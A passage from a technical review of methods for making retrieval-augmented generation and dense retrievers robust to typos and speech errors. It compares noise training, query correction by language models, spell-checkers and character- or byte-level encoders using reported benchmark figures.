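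The noise-trained retriever removed only about 15% of the loss (0.56 of 3.80 points). It also scored 0.49 points higher on clean questions, so nearly half of its advantage on the noisy set was not due to robustness. On HotpotQA, the set it was trained on, it scored slightly lower than the ordinary retriever with Llama 3 (33.3 against 34.8) when 20% of the questions were corrupted. The researchers suggest that an imbalance in the training data may be responsible.

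#### Swapping clean and corrupted parts

A preliminary experiment helps to explain why the gain was so small. For each corrupted question from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, the researchers gave the language model every combination of two questions and two sets of passages:

| Question given to the model | Passages found with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted | Corrupted question | Worst |
| Corrupted | Clean question | Better |
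| Clean | Corrupted question | Better |
| Clean | Clean question | Best |

Both the retriever and the language model contribute to the loss, because better passages helped even when the model read the corrupted question, and a clean question helped even when the passages came from a search with the corrupted one. A noise-trained retriever can at best return the passages that the clean question would have found, as in the second row, but the language model still receives the corrupted question.

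The differences between the four F1 scores determine how much is left to gain. Suppose, as an invented example, that the scores were 23, 34, 31 and 42. Perfect retrieval would recover 11 of the 19 lost points, and recovering the other 8 would require correcting the question or making the language model more robust. Developers can measure the real scores if they have clean and corrupted versions of the same questions.

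The noise-trained retriever probably fell well short of perfect retrieval too, since even the best methods for training BERT retrievers left a clear gap between clean and misspelt queries. *QE-RAG* reports answer quality, which doesn't show how often the trained retriever still found the wrong passages.

The language model seems to account for more of the problem in this experiment than in the tests with correct passages. The amount of noise may explain part of the difference. Models recovered best when only 10% of the words contained typos, whereas the *QE-RAG* generator selected about 30%. The models in the oracle setting also received only correct passages, while a retriever can return irrelevant ones even for a clean question.

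### Asking a language model to correct the question

The simplest way to use a language model against typos is to ask it to fix the question before the search. In the *QE-RAG* experiments, this lowered scores far more than the typos did. Average F1 fell from 41.84 to 27.93 on clean questions and from 38.04 to 26.89 when 20% of the questions were corrupted. On clean TriviaQA questions, Llama 3's score dropped from 63.3 to 34.0.

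The researchers attribute the damage to overcorrection. Language models tend to produce common, fluent wording, so they also rewrite parts of a question that were correct. For example, they can replace an unusual name with a more familiar one. Retrieving more passages for the rewritten question did little to help.

Corruption lowered this method's score by only 1.04 points, but its clean score was also much lower. HyDE has the language model write an imaginary passage that answers the question, then searches with that passage. Its score fell by only 0.67 points, from a clean score of 12.83.

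Telling the model to consider possible errors while answering, without changing the question, had almost no effect. The model scored 41.76 on clean questions and 37.94 on the noisy set, both within 0.1 of standard RAG.

#### Training the corrector

Fine-tuning made correction useful. The method works in four steps:

1. The noise-trained retriever searches with the question as the user typed it.
2. The language model receives the question, the retrieved passages and an instruction to correct the question.
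3. The retriever searches again with the corrected question.
4. The language model answers the corrected question using the new passages.

For step 2, the researchers trained the model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions, of which 20% contained errors. The target was always the clean question. They used LoRA, a method that keeps the model's original weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. If x is the typed question with its passages, p the instruction and yₜ the t-th token of the clean question, the loss for one example is

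L = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, p, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

This rewards the model for writing the clean question token by token. In about 800 of the 1,000 examples, the typed question was already clean, so the model had to copy it, which probably taught it to leave correct questions unchanged. On the clean test sets, the system scored 42.33 both with and without the model's correction step.

The passages can help the corrector with rare names. If someone asks about "Toni Morisson", a passage that mentions "Toni Morrison" shows the correct spelling. But the researchers found that passages can also lead a model with no training in correcting questions to start answering the question instead.

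Correction recovered about 43% of the performance that standard RAG lost on noisy questions, compared with 15% for the noise-trained retriever alone. It helped more because a clean question improves both the search and the language model's reading. Adding correction to four other RAG methods also raised the score in 23 of 24 combinations of method and dataset. These tests used Llama 3 and datasets with 20% of the questions corrupted.

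The method adds a second search and an extra call to the language model for every question, including the clean ones. The corrector was trained on the same kinds of generated error that appeared in the test, so the gain could be smaller on questions that real users misspelt.

### Training the language model to answer noisy questions

A developer could train the language model to answer noisy questions as they are, which would avoid the extra call to a corrector like the one trained in *QE-RAG*. None of the studies in this section tried this, but *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* calls for training that takes noise into account, and Kodavali and Singh plan to explore fine-tuning as a remedy.

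Two of the methods for retrievers would carry over easily. The first is plain augmentation: corrupt some questions, keep the correct answers and fine-tune as usual. If x is now the clean question, x′ the misspelt one and yₜ the t-th token of the correct answer, the loss on a misspelt question is

L_aug = −Σ log P(yₜ | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

The second is consistency training, which works like self-teaching. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to every possible next token after the clean and the misspelt question:

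L_cons = Σ KL( P(· | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ P(· | x′, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ).

Suppose someone asks for "the capital of austrlia", which could be a typo for Australia or Austria. The probabilities below are invented and assume that each city is a single token.

| Next token | Clean question | Misspelt question |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Sydney | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Vienna | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The augmentation loss is −log 0.40 = 0.92, and the consistency loss is 0.55 + 0 − 0.11 = 0.44. Consistency training doesn't need correct answers from a human, because the model can generate an answer to the clean question and use it as y. As with self-teaching, the model also copies its mistakes on clean questions.

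Evidence from related tasks suggests that language models can learn to handle noise. Training on simple noise helped Karpukhin and colleagues' translation model handle misspelt German, and helped Steger and colleagues' Llama model handle unusual token splits.

Developers training a model for RAG must also choose which passages to include with each question. If every misspelt question comes with the correct passages, the training data lacks the irrelevant passages that retrievers often return when a question has typos. If all the passages are irrelevant but the target is still the correct answer, the model learns to ignore its sources and answer from memory. A reasonable starting point is to use whatever the retriever returns for the misspelt question, and to change the target to "the passages don't contain the answer" when that is true. Developers should also leave out questions about spelling,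 such as whether "recieve" is correct, since a model that treats both spellings alike can't answer them.

A fair test would fine-tune three copies of the same model on the same questions: one with the questions left clean, one with typos in half of them, and one with the consistency loss added. Each copy would answer clean and misspelt test questions with the same fixed passages, so any difference comes from the language model. Repeating the test with passages from the retriever would show how much of the gain remains in the full system.

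## Where training on noise stops helping

In the RAG experiments, a noise-trained retriever recovered only a small part of the performance lost to typos, and no noise-trained retriever has scored as well on misspelt queries as on clean ones. In retriever experiments, typos in important words and errors unlike those in training remain large weaknesses. Researchers also warn that robustness training can make a model treat different inputs as the same, and that it may not protect against inputs designed to defeat the model. The evidence for these last two problems comes from other tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits.

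### Typos in the words that matter most

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas tested their retrievers on MS MARCO with typos in random words, then with typos only in words other than stopwords, and finally with typos only in phrases that the question shares with its relevant passage. To find these phrases, most of which are names, they looked for runs of words that occur in both texts. For example, the question "Who was the president of the united states during wwi?" shares "president of the united states" with a passage on Woodrow Wilson.

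The noise-trained retriever in this table combines augmentation with the query loss, which was their best method. The scores are MRR@10.

| Where the typos are | Trained on clean questions | Noise-trained | Share of its clean score the noise-trained retriever keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.281 | 0.291 | – |
| Random words | 0.151 | 0.228 | 78% |
| Words other than stopwords | 0.118 | 0.195 | 67% |
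| Phrases shared with the passage | 0.105 | 0.176 | 60% |

Noise training added between 0.071 and 0.077 in all three tests, so it helped about as much with names as with other words. But typos in names do more damage to begin with, so more remains after training. With typos in the shared phrases, the noise-trained retriever's first 1,000 results contained 80% of the relevant passages, compared with 94% for clean questions.

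Typos reduced retrieval accuracy less on the longer questions of Natural Questions. The top five passages contained an answer for 53% of the questions with typos in the shared phrases and 67% of the clean ones, so the retriever kept 79% of its clean score.

#### Rare words

Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also grouped the MS MARCO test questions by how often the misspelt words occurred in the training questions. The retrievers found fewer relevant passages as these words became rarer. This was true even of the noise-trained retriever, although its lead over the others grew.

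A likely reason is that a common word like "president" appears in many training questions, with a different typo each time. A rare name may appear once or never, so the encoder has to rely on what it learned from typos in other words. Names also differ more between the training and test questions than ordinary words do, which helps explain the low scores in the last row of the table.

#### Whether the retriever just ignores misspelt words

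A retriever could become more robust by learning to ignore misspelt words. In "Where was president Lincoln born?", that would work if the typo were in "was", but not if it were in "Lincoln". To test whether noise training teaches the encoder only to ignore typos, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas deleted the misspelt words and gave the shortened questions to the retriever trained on clean text. If it does, that retriever should have scored about the same as the one trained on noise.

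They compared the results by how important the misspelt words were to the question. Their measure uses inverse document frequency (IDF), which is higher for words that occur in fewer passages:

importance(w) = IDF(w) / Σ IDF(all words in the question).

Suppose the five words of the Lincoln question have IDFs of 2, 1, 4, 7 and 4, which add up to 18. "Lincoln" then has an importance of 7/18, or 39%, and "was" has 6%.

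The noise-trained retriever did better than deleting the misspelt words, however important those words were. The gap was small for unimportant words and large for important ones, so the noise-trained encoder seems to get some information from the misspelt word.

The test isn't conclusive, because the comparison retriever had never trained on questions with missing words. Comparing against one that had would show how much of the advantage comes from reading the misspelt word and how much from making better use of the remaining words.

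#### Testing and repairing this weakness

An average over random typos hides this problem, so developers should report separate scores for typos in names and other rare words. They can take the names from search logs or, when no list of names is available, use IDF to identify the important words.

One possible fix is to have the generator pick words in proportion to their importance. It would then misspell "Lincoln" in 39% of the altered copies of that question, compared with 20% if it picked all five words equally often. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas did not try this. They suggest letting the model learn from short groups of letters, or comparing questions and passages word by word, but both require a different kind of retriever.

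### Speech errors and other unfamiliar noise

Training on noise works best when the queries contain the same kind of noise. *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* shows this limit for spoken questions. Typing errors usually produce strings that aren't words, such as "ownrr" for "owner". Speech recognisers often produce correctly spelled words, such as "retting" for "reading". They also split words in the wrong places and write rare names as they sound. A retriever that has learned to interpret misspelled words gets no sign that "retting" is an error.

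On MS MARCO, speech errors from a synthetic voice cut the MRR@10 of a retriever trained on clean questions by 58%. Keyword search with BM25 did slightly worse, losing 63%.

Plain typo training recovered little of this loss. The strongest typo-trained model tested, which used self-teaching and a character-level encoder, scored 0.164 on spoken questions, about half its score of 0.325 on clean ones. The retriever trained on speech errors kept 63% of its clean score. It scored higher than the typo-trained model on spoken questions but lower on clean ones.

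#### Other accents

All the training errors came from a synthetic American voice. The researchers tested the trained retriever on Natural Questions read by synthetic voices with three accents:

| Voice | Word error rate | Answer in the top five passages |
|---|---|---|
| American | 20.7% | 54.8% |
| Australian | 21.0% | 53.5% |
| Indian | 24.8% | 46.4% |

The Indian voice raised the word error rate by four percentage points, but the share of questions with an answer fell by more than eight. The recogniser may have made different mistakes with this voice, or mistakes in more important words. The paper gives no results for an untrained retriever on the Australian and Indian voices, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of training carried over to them.

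Training a separate retriever for each accent would be expensive, and speech software covers only some accents.

#### Questions read by people

The 700 questions recorded by people were harder still, with a word error rate of about 40%. The table compares them with the same questions read by the synthetic voice, and shows the share with an answer in the top five passages:

| Training | Synthetic American voice | Human voices |
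|---|---|---|
| Clean questions | 38.9% | 16.6% |
| Typos | 46.9% | 24.8% |
| Synthetic speech errors | 55.4% | 30.0% |

The researchers conclude that training on synthetic noise does not generalise well to human speech. The low scores in the last column support this conclusion, but most of the gain from training carried over. Training on synthetic speech errors added 16.5 percentage points on the synthetic voice and 13.3 on the human voices, about four fifths as much. Training on typos added about 8 points on both. Much of the remaining loss probably comes from the recogniser, which made about twice as many errors on the human recordings.

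Typo training also achieved a larger share of speech training's gain on the human voices (61%) than on the synthetic voice (49%). Part of what a retriever learns from synthetic speech errors seems to be specific to that voice.

Training on noise that matches the noise in real queries helps even in small amounts. The retriever found an answer in its top five results for 41.9% of spoken Natural Questions with no speech errors in training, 44.3% with 400 noisy questions, 48.7% with 4,000 and 54.8% with 40,000. A developer with a voice product could start by collecting a few thousand real transcripts with their corrections. None of these experiments used human recordings for training, so the benefit from real transcripts could be larger or smaller.

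Developers can check how far a retriever's robustness extends by leaving one kind of error out of training and using it only for testing. If the retriever scores well on the kinds it was trained on but poorly on the omitted kind, it has learned to handle particular errors rather than errors in general.

### Synthetic and human errors in translation

Researchers on machine translation ran this kind of test years before those on dense retrieval. For *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk trained copies of a translation model on different kinds of noise and tested each copy on all of them. The model built its representation of each word from the letters. These are the BLEU scores for translation from German into English:

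| Noise in training | Clean text | Scrambled letters | Keyboard slips | Human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled letters | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard slips | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Scrambled letters and keyboard slips | 32.0 | 31.6 | 31.2 | 15.6 |
| Human errors | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| All three | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Each copy of the model did well on the kind of noise it was trained on and badly on the others. Training on scrambled letters even made the model worse at handling keyboard slips. Training on a mixture gave good results on every kind of noise in it, but lowered scores on clean text by up to 3.5 points. Training on the two synthetic kinds together barely helped with human errors.

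The score of 34.6 for human errors is probably too optimistic as a guide to how the model would handle new misspellings. The misspellings in the training and test texts came from the same lists, so the model had already seen many of the test errors.

#### Why some synthetic noise transfers

Belinkov and Bisk also read about 40 of the German errors. About a third left out a letter, as in "erfaren" for "erfahren", and another third reflected how the word sounds, as in "Tud" for "Tut". Neither scrambling nor keyboard slips produce such errors, since both keep the word's length.

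This fits the later finding by Karpukhin and colleagues that random deletions matter most. When they trained with a single kind of noise, deletions raised the BLEU score on heavily misspelt German from 12.5 to 17.4, insertions raised it to 15.0 and swaps to 14.0, while substitutions lowered it to 12.0. The full mixture raised it to 23.3. Karpukhin and colleagues also drew new noise each time a sentence came up, whereas Belinkov and Bisk used one fixed noisy text. But swaps and substitutions did little even with new noise each time, so the choice of noise must explain much of the disagreement between the two papers.

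The mixture recovered 50% of the loss from human errors in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. The Czech errors came from essays by language learners, who also make grammar mistakes that random letter changes don't imitate.

Noise training had almost no effect on translations of Reddit posts. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 from French to English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 in the other direction. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that such posts contain few spelling errors. They are hard to translate because of slang, new names and shortenings such as "catho" for "catholique", which drops five letters at once. Developers can check whether typos are the problem by reading a sample of failed queries before training on typos.

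#### Larger models

Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, write that it is still an open question, with contradictory results, whether training on synthetic errors makes models robust to human ones. Their experiments suggest that large models depend less on such training. They measured translation quality with COMET, a learned metric, and estimated how many COMET points each model would lose if every word contained an error.

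If two letters were swapped in every English word, a small model trained only to translate English into German would lose about 74 of its 85 points. TowerInstruct, a language model with 7 billion parameters, would lose 19 of 88, and GPT-3.5 would lose 4 of 89. None of the open models tested used a technique designed to make them robust.

The advantage also held for errors made by people. Peters and Martins translated social media posts along with versions that people had cleaned up by hand. With the small model, the estimated quality of the German translations was 6.5 points lower for the original posts than for the cleaned ones. The gap was 1.7 points with TowerInstruct and 1.2 with GPT-3.5.

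Model size alone doesn't explain this. Two multilingual translation models with 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters responded very differently to swapped letters, and one did nearly as badly as the small model. The variety of the training text may matter more, but the experiments didn't isolate its effect.

Large retrievers have a similar advantage with typos, but it is also limited. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness is specific to the kind of change, because the models that coped best with typos still lost at least a fifth of their score on MS MARCO when synonyms replaced words in the queries.

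### Queries that should get different results

Noise training teaches a retriever to give similar results for similar-looking queries. Taken too far, this becomes a mistake of its own, because a small change in spelling can make a different query. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call this excessive invariance. Let f(x) be a model's answer for an input x, O(x) the answer that people consider right, and x′ a slightly altered input. If the model answers x correctly, it can fail on x′ in two ways:

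- Excessive sensitivity: f(x′) ≠ f(x), although O(x′) = O(x).
- Excessive invariance: f(x′) = f(x), although O(x′) ≠ O(x).

A search that fails because of a typo shows excessive sensitivity, the error that noise training is meant to reduce. The usual tests on distorted queries measure only this error. They can't detect excessive invariance, where a model ignores a change that should alter the result, because they score the original passage as correct for every altered query.

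#### Why no limit on typos is safe

Consider a search for a diet for high blood pressure:

| Query | Letter changes | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| hypertension diet | 0 | Advice on high blood pressure |
| hypotension diet | 2 | Advice on low blood pressure |
| hipertenshun diet | 3 | Advice on high blood pressure |

A retriever that gives the same results for every query within three letter changes of "hypertension" handles the misspelling "hipertenshun", but it also gives people who search for "hypotension" (low blood pressure) the wrong advice. A limit of one change avoids that mistake but doesn't handle the misspelling. Counting letter changes can't separate the two cases, because "hypotension" is closer to "hypertension" than "hipertenshun" is.

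Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect measure of distance between inputs is as hard as solving the whole task. If a measure always placed inputs with the same correct label closer together than inputs with different labels, anyone could label a new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

Noise-trained retrievers may not make this mistake often, because they don't follow a fixed limit and they also train on clean queries. If the training data contains questions about both hypertension and hypotension, the contrastive loss pulls each question towards its own passage. The risk is greatest for pairs of rare words, and for generators that corrupt queries so strongly that some are paired with the wrong passage.

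#### Evidence from digits and sentence pairs

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated the problem on images of handwritten digits. They used a classifier whose answer was mathematically proven to stay the same on 87% of the test images under any change within a set limit per pixel. They then used a program to alter digits within that limit to make them look like other digits to people. The classifier agreed with people's labels on only 60% of the altered images. In their comparisons, models that were more robust to ordinary small changes disagreed with people more often.

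The closest test on text is in *Balanced Adversarial Training* by Chen, Ji and Evans (2022). They trained BERT to decide whether two Quora questions are duplicates, then tried to fool it in two ways. In the synonym test, they replaced words with synonyms until the model changed its answer, which it shouldn't have done. In the antonym test, they replaced one word with its opposite and counted how often the model still called the questions duplicates. The table shows how often each method fooled the model.

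| Training | Accuracy on unchanged questions | Synonym test | Antonym test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90.8% | 21.2% | 44.9% |
| Random synonyms | 90.9% | 4.8% | 50.1% |
| Harmful synonyms, chosen by a search | 90.7% | 14.7% | 36.3% |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 90.8% | 15.7% | 16.2% |

Training on random synonyms made BERT much less sensitive to harmless changes, but also somewhat less sensitive to important ones. The same happened in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where failures on antonyms rose from 57% to 63%. The problem did not show up in accuracy on the unchanged questions.

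The trade-off doesn't always occur. Training on harmful synonyms improved both results for BERT on the Quora questions, but it made the antonym result slightly worse for RoBERTa, a related model.

Some of the counted failures may also be correct answers. Chen and colleagues assumed that an antonym usually changes the right answer and did not have people check each case. One of their examples changes "difference between analog and digital system" to "sameness between analog and digital system", but a search engine could reasonably return the same page for both.

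#### Teaching the model what not to ignore

The last row of the table shows a repair. Chen and colleagues added a loss that compares three versions of each input:

L = max(0, d(x, x_s) − d(x, x_a) + m).

d is the distance between the model's representations, x_s is the version of the original with synonyms, x_a is the version with an antonym, and m is a margin. If x_s is 0.2 away from the original, x_a is 0.3 away and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.9. Training reduces the loss by pulling x_s closer and pushing x_a away. The repair removed some of the protection against synonyms that training on random synonyms had provided.

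For a retriever, x_s could be a misspelt query and x_a a real query that looks similar but needs a different passage, such as "hypotension diet". CAPOT's loss has the same form but uses another query chosen at random, which is usually much easier to tell apart from the original. Nobody in the retrieval experiments described here trained on such near misses or measured excessive invariance directly.

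Most noise-trained retrievers keep their scores on clean queries, which is somewhat reassuring, but an average can hide rare cases where the retriever confuses queries with different meanings. If 1% of clean queries closely resemble a query with a different meaning, and noise training halves their MRR@10 from 0.30 to 0.15, the overall score falls by only 0.0015, which is too little to notice.

A direct test uses pairs of correctly spelled queries that differ by one or two letters and have different relevant passages. Developers can find such pairs in a search log or a list of drug names, places or product codes. For each query, they check whether the other query's passage ranks above the right one, before and after noise training. If this happens more often after noise training, they can add such pairs to the training data, each query with its own passage.

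### People who look for weaknesses

In their survey of robust retrieval, Liu and colleagues separate robustness to unfamiliar queries and documents from robustness to deliberate manipulation, because someone who wants a search to fail can study the system and keep trying until an attack works. Good results on generated typos are evidence only of the first kind of robustness.

A defence can do well against the changes its developers anticipated and fail against inputs that someone chooses after seeing it. The digit classifier, for example, agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program but only 12% of those altered by hand within the same limit. Its guarantee was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed a constant answer even where the right answer had changed.

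An attacker's knowledge of the retriever also matters. In experiments by Li and colleagues, attackers planted 50 passages in the collection to get at least one into the top 20 results. They succeeded for 89% to more than 99% of the test queries, depending on the dataset, when they had full access to Contriever, but for less than 1% when they used passages designed for a different retriever. Li and colleagues warn that outsiders with better methods could do much more damage. The attacks altered the collection rather than the queries, and the study didn't train any retriever on noise, so it doesn't show how well noise training protects against attackers with inside knowledge.

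Most search engines can ignore this problem when deciding whether to train on typos. It matters when someone gains from a failure, for example if a marketplace uses the same encoder to detect listings for banned goods. Developers of such a system shouldn't count noise training as a security measure. They need testers who know how the defence works and try to break it again after every change, because a fixed set of test queries only measures resistance to past attacks.

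## Correcting the query or changing the encoder instead

Besides fine-tuning a retriever on noisy queries, developers can handle typos by correcting the query before the search, using an encoder that processes characters instead of subword tokens, or adding typos to the encoder's pre-training text. They can use any of these methods instead of noisy fine-tuning or alongside it.

### A spell-checker before the search

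A spell-checker corrects "sydeny climate" to "sydney climate" before the retriever searches. The retriever doesn't need retraining, and the passage index stays the same.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Typos Correction Training Against Misspellings from Text-to-Text Transformers*, placed three spell-checkers in front of two dense retrievers that had no noise training. The retrievers were CharacterBERT, which works with letters, and Sentence-T5, which uses the language model T5. One spell-checker, pyspellchecker, is a free program that relies on a dictionary. The other two are online services from Microsoft and Google. The table shows MRR@10 on misspelt MS MARCO queries, with clean queries in brackets:

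| Spell-checker | CharacterBERT | Sentence-T5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.160 (0.321) | 0.185 (0.321) |
| pyspellchecker | 0.230 (0.273) | 0.247 (0.284) |
| Microsoft | 0.299 (0.320) | 0.305 (0.320) |
| Google | 0.294 (0.322) | 0.299 (0.320) |

The two online services closed 83% to 88% of the gap between misspelt and clean queries. DST, the best of the BERT training methods in its own comparison, closed 62%.

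The dictionary program damaged correct queries so much that it would make most search engines worse. Its gain on misspelt queries outweighs its loss on correct ones only if about 40% of queries contain a typo, and estimates for web search are 10–15%.

#### Names and rare terms

Names and rare terms probably account for much of the damage done by dictionary-based spelling correctors, because many of them are missing from dictionaries. A corrector could replace the product name "theraderm" with an ordinary word. It would also miss the typo in "how to wash a coat" when the user meant "boat", since both words are in the dictionary.

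Microsoft's service takes the surrounding words into account and has learned from real users' typos. It hardly changed the average scores on clean queries, though it may still have badly altered a few names. MS MARCO's questions also come from the logs of Microsoft's search engine, so the service may suit them unusually well. Developers whose users search for part numbers or the names of internal projects should test a spell-checker on those queries first.

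#### Comparison with noise training

In 2023, Zhuang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on typos worked less well than correcting queries with a strong spell-checker. CharacterBERT with self-teaching scored 0.262 on misspelt MS MARCO queries. The same encoder without noise training scored 0.304 when Microsoft's spell-checker corrected the queries first.

The difference was much larger on the 60 real typos of DL-Typo, where nDCG@10 was 0.473 with self-teaching and 0.714 with the spell-checker. The hand-corrected queries scored 0.715, so the spell-checker undid almost all of the drop in score caused by the typos.

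#### Delay

Online correction is slow. Xie and colleagues measured an average of 271 milliseconds per query for Microsoft's service and 437 for Google's, which returned a whole page of search results along with the correction. Searching the index took about 230 milliseconds, so correcting the query with either service more than doubled the total time. These figures depend on how busy the services were.

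A small corrector on the developer's own servers can be much faster. *Low-Latency Spell Correction for Japanese Music Search Queries* (2026) describes a six-layer model designed to respond in under 4 milliseconds. The model can be this fast partly because music queries are short, so it outputs only 6.4 tokens on average. Its tokenizer learned its vocabulary from titles in the music catalogue, which makes the model more likely to get unusual titles right than it would be with a general vocabulary.

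#### Using both

Neither Xie and colleagues nor Zhuang and colleagues put a spell-checker in front of a noise-trained retriever. Combining the two would probably help only a little with ordinary typos. After Microsoft's correction, the two retrievers in the table scored only 0.016 and 0.022 below their results on clean queries without a spell-checker, so noise training could add roughly that much at most.

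Noise training would matter more for errors that the spell-checker misses. Developers who already have a good spell-checker should therefore measure the benefit of noise training on corrected queries, because results on uncorrected queries would exaggerate it. They could also search with both the typed and the corrected query and merge the results, which requires a second search but keeps a wrong correction from removing the right passage.

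Language models can act as spell-checkers too, but without training for the task they tend to rewrite correct questions, as the *QE-RAG* experiments showed.

### ToCoTR: correction as part of training

Xie and colleagues' own method, ToCoTR, trains the retriever to correct spelling so that no separate program has to run before the search. It uses T5, which has an encoder for the input text and a decoder that writes the output. Training works as follows:

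1. A program puts typos into 80% of the training texts, in about a fifth of the words of each. It adds a marker on either side of every misspelt word.
2. T5 learns to write out the original text. The loss is −log P(original text | misspelt text).
3. The corrected model becomes the starting point for a retriever, which then trains with the contrastive loss and self-teaching.

The retriever uses the decoder's first output as the vector for a query or passage. It doesn't generate a corrected query, which keeps encoding time down to 1.2 milliseconds, though a BERT retriever takes 0.2.

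ToCoTR scored 0.313 on misspelt MS MARCO queries and 0.344 on clean ones. Without correction training it scored 0.287 and 0.339, and without self-teaching it scored 0.273 and 0.341. Correction training therefore added 0.026 on misspelt queries, less than the 0.040 from self-teaching.

Inserting letters or swapping adjacent ones lowered ToCoTR's score by 6–7%, while deletions and substitutions lowered it by 10–12%. Insertions and swaps probably did less damage because they keep all the original letters in the word.

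Xie and colleagues conclude that ToCoTR outperforms all the spell-checker combinations, the best of which scored 0.305. But ToCoTR was trained with irrelevant passages that another retriever had selected as hard to tell from the relevant one. When trained with ordinary keyword-search results instead, it scored 0.298, slightly below the best combination. ToCoTR's score was also 9% lower on queries with typos than on clean ones, while the drop for Sentence-T5 with Microsoft's spell-checker was 5%. ToCoTR's overall lead thus comes more from better retrieval than from better handling of typos.

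The gain carried over to questions from ANTIQUE, a collection ToCoTR had not been trained on. On misspelt questions, ToCoTR's nDCG@10 was 0.261, compared with 0.208 for Sentence-T5. On clean questions, ToCoTR scored slightly lower than Sentence-T5, at 0.286 against 0.300.

### Encoders that work with letters

CharacterBERT (El Boukkouri et al., 2020) replaces BERT's table of token vectors with a small network that builds one vector for each word from its letters. The network passes a set of pattern detectors along the word and keeps each detector's strongest response. "Nature" and "natuee" share the letter groups "nat" and "atu", so some detectors respond the same way to both words. CharacterBERT also keeps the misspelt word as a single unit, whereas BERT splits it into three tokens. The later layers work as they do in BERT.

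*Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* compares the two encoders under the same training methods. These are the MRR@10 scores on misspelt MS MARCO queries, with clean queries in brackets:

| Training | BERT | CharacterBERT |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.143 (0.331) | 0.162 (0.321) |
| Augmentation | 0.227 (0.334) | 0.258 (0.326) |
| Self-teaching | 0.237 (0.333) | 0.274 (0.332) |
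| DST | 0.260 (0.336) | 0.288 (0.332) |

Changing the encoder alone added 0.019, while training BERT with DST added 0.117. Doing both added 0.145, about the sum of the separate gains. CharacterBERT with plain augmentation did about as well as BERT with DST, so developers can choose between a different encoder and a more complicated loss.

Without noise training, CharacterBERT did no better than BERT on DL-Typo (nDCG@10 of 0.268 against 0.276), but with DST it did much better (0.529 against 0.432). The similarity in spelling between a typo and the intended word apparently helps most once training has taught the encoder to use it.

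#### A test where the encoder mattered more

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found a larger benefit from encoding text as individual characters. They gave four encoders the same contrastive training on clean text, then replaced 10% of the characters in a sentence similarity test. CANINE, which treats every character as a token, kept 70% of its clean score, while BERT and two related subword encoders kept between 49% and 55%. In a separate experiment, noise training raised the share that BERT kept from 52% to 59%.

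The encoder therefore made more difference than noise training, the reverse of the result for CharacterBERT. The high noise level may explain part of this. If each character has a 10% chance of changing, a six-letter word has a 47% chance of containing an error, so most sentences contain several errors. CANINE also differs from CharacterBERT, and the noise training used a simpler method than DST. The retrieval results above are more relevant to short queries with one typo each.

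#### Keeping tokens but changing them

Developers can also make subword tokens less sensitive to spelling. *Surface-Form Neural Sparse Retrieval* (2026) describes a music search encoder whose tokens have at most three characters, so "p!nk" and "pink" share more tokens. The developers pre-trained the encoder from scratch on real music queries, which already contain users' misspellings. They designed it to match names that look alike and accepted that it would be less suited to matching synonyms.

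The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* describes RobEn, a method that gives a word and its likely typos the same token. In its simplest form, RobEn also groups real words that share a typo. "Boat" and "coat" both become "oat" when the first letter is missing, so they could end up with the same token, and no amount of training would then let the model tell them apart.

### Byte-level language models

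Language models can avoid word pieces too, by processing text as single bytes, one for each English letter. Recent results on typos are mixed.

In the tokenizer comparison by Altıntaş and colleagues, the byte-level ByT5 model was only about average on English typos and similar noise. It did better on English spelling and grammar errors, losing 4% of its accuracy against an average of 11%. The model with the TokenMonster tokenizer, which uses subwords, did best on typos and similar noise, losing 10%, so robustness to typos may not require a byte-level model. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that TokenMonster helps because it splits the same word in fewer different ways.

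Splitting text into bytes also makes the input sequence longer. In the same experiment, 100 billion tokens covered about 471 gigabytes of text with the Gemma 2 tokenizer but only 100 gigabytes with ByT5. A byte-level model needs nearly five times as many steps to process the same text, unless its design compresses the sequence.

*One Byte, One Token* (2026) describes converting a language model with 27 billion parameters from subwords to bytes. Its score on Chinese character-level tasks rose from 54.4% to 64.0%, but the difference shrank to little more than one point when the model could reason before answering. The converted model's outputs were two to four times as long, and it lost some knowledge of how Chinese characters sound and how many strokes they have. A model that does well on these tasks can work with spelling but may still misunderstand misspelt questions.

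Two smaller studies tested typos directly:

- *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) keeps an ordinary subword tokenizer but builds each token's vector from its bytes, so sequences stay short. On 110 pairs of clean and misspelt prompts, a model with 124 million parameters was more robust with these vectors than with ordinary ones. It still failed when it didn't know the fact in question.
- *KOMBO* (2026) compares text units for Korean. Models that used single characters or the letters within them lost accuracy more slowly than subword models as the typo rate rose to 40%.

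These results don't show how well a byte-level model would retrieve passages for misspelt queries. Fine-tuning an existing language model on noisy text also takes much less compute than replacing its tokenizer. Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on noisy text by training about 0.5% of its parameters. Its accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive rose by 5% with light noise and 19% with heavy noise, and stayed the same on clean reviews.

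### ToRoDer: pre-training on misspelt text

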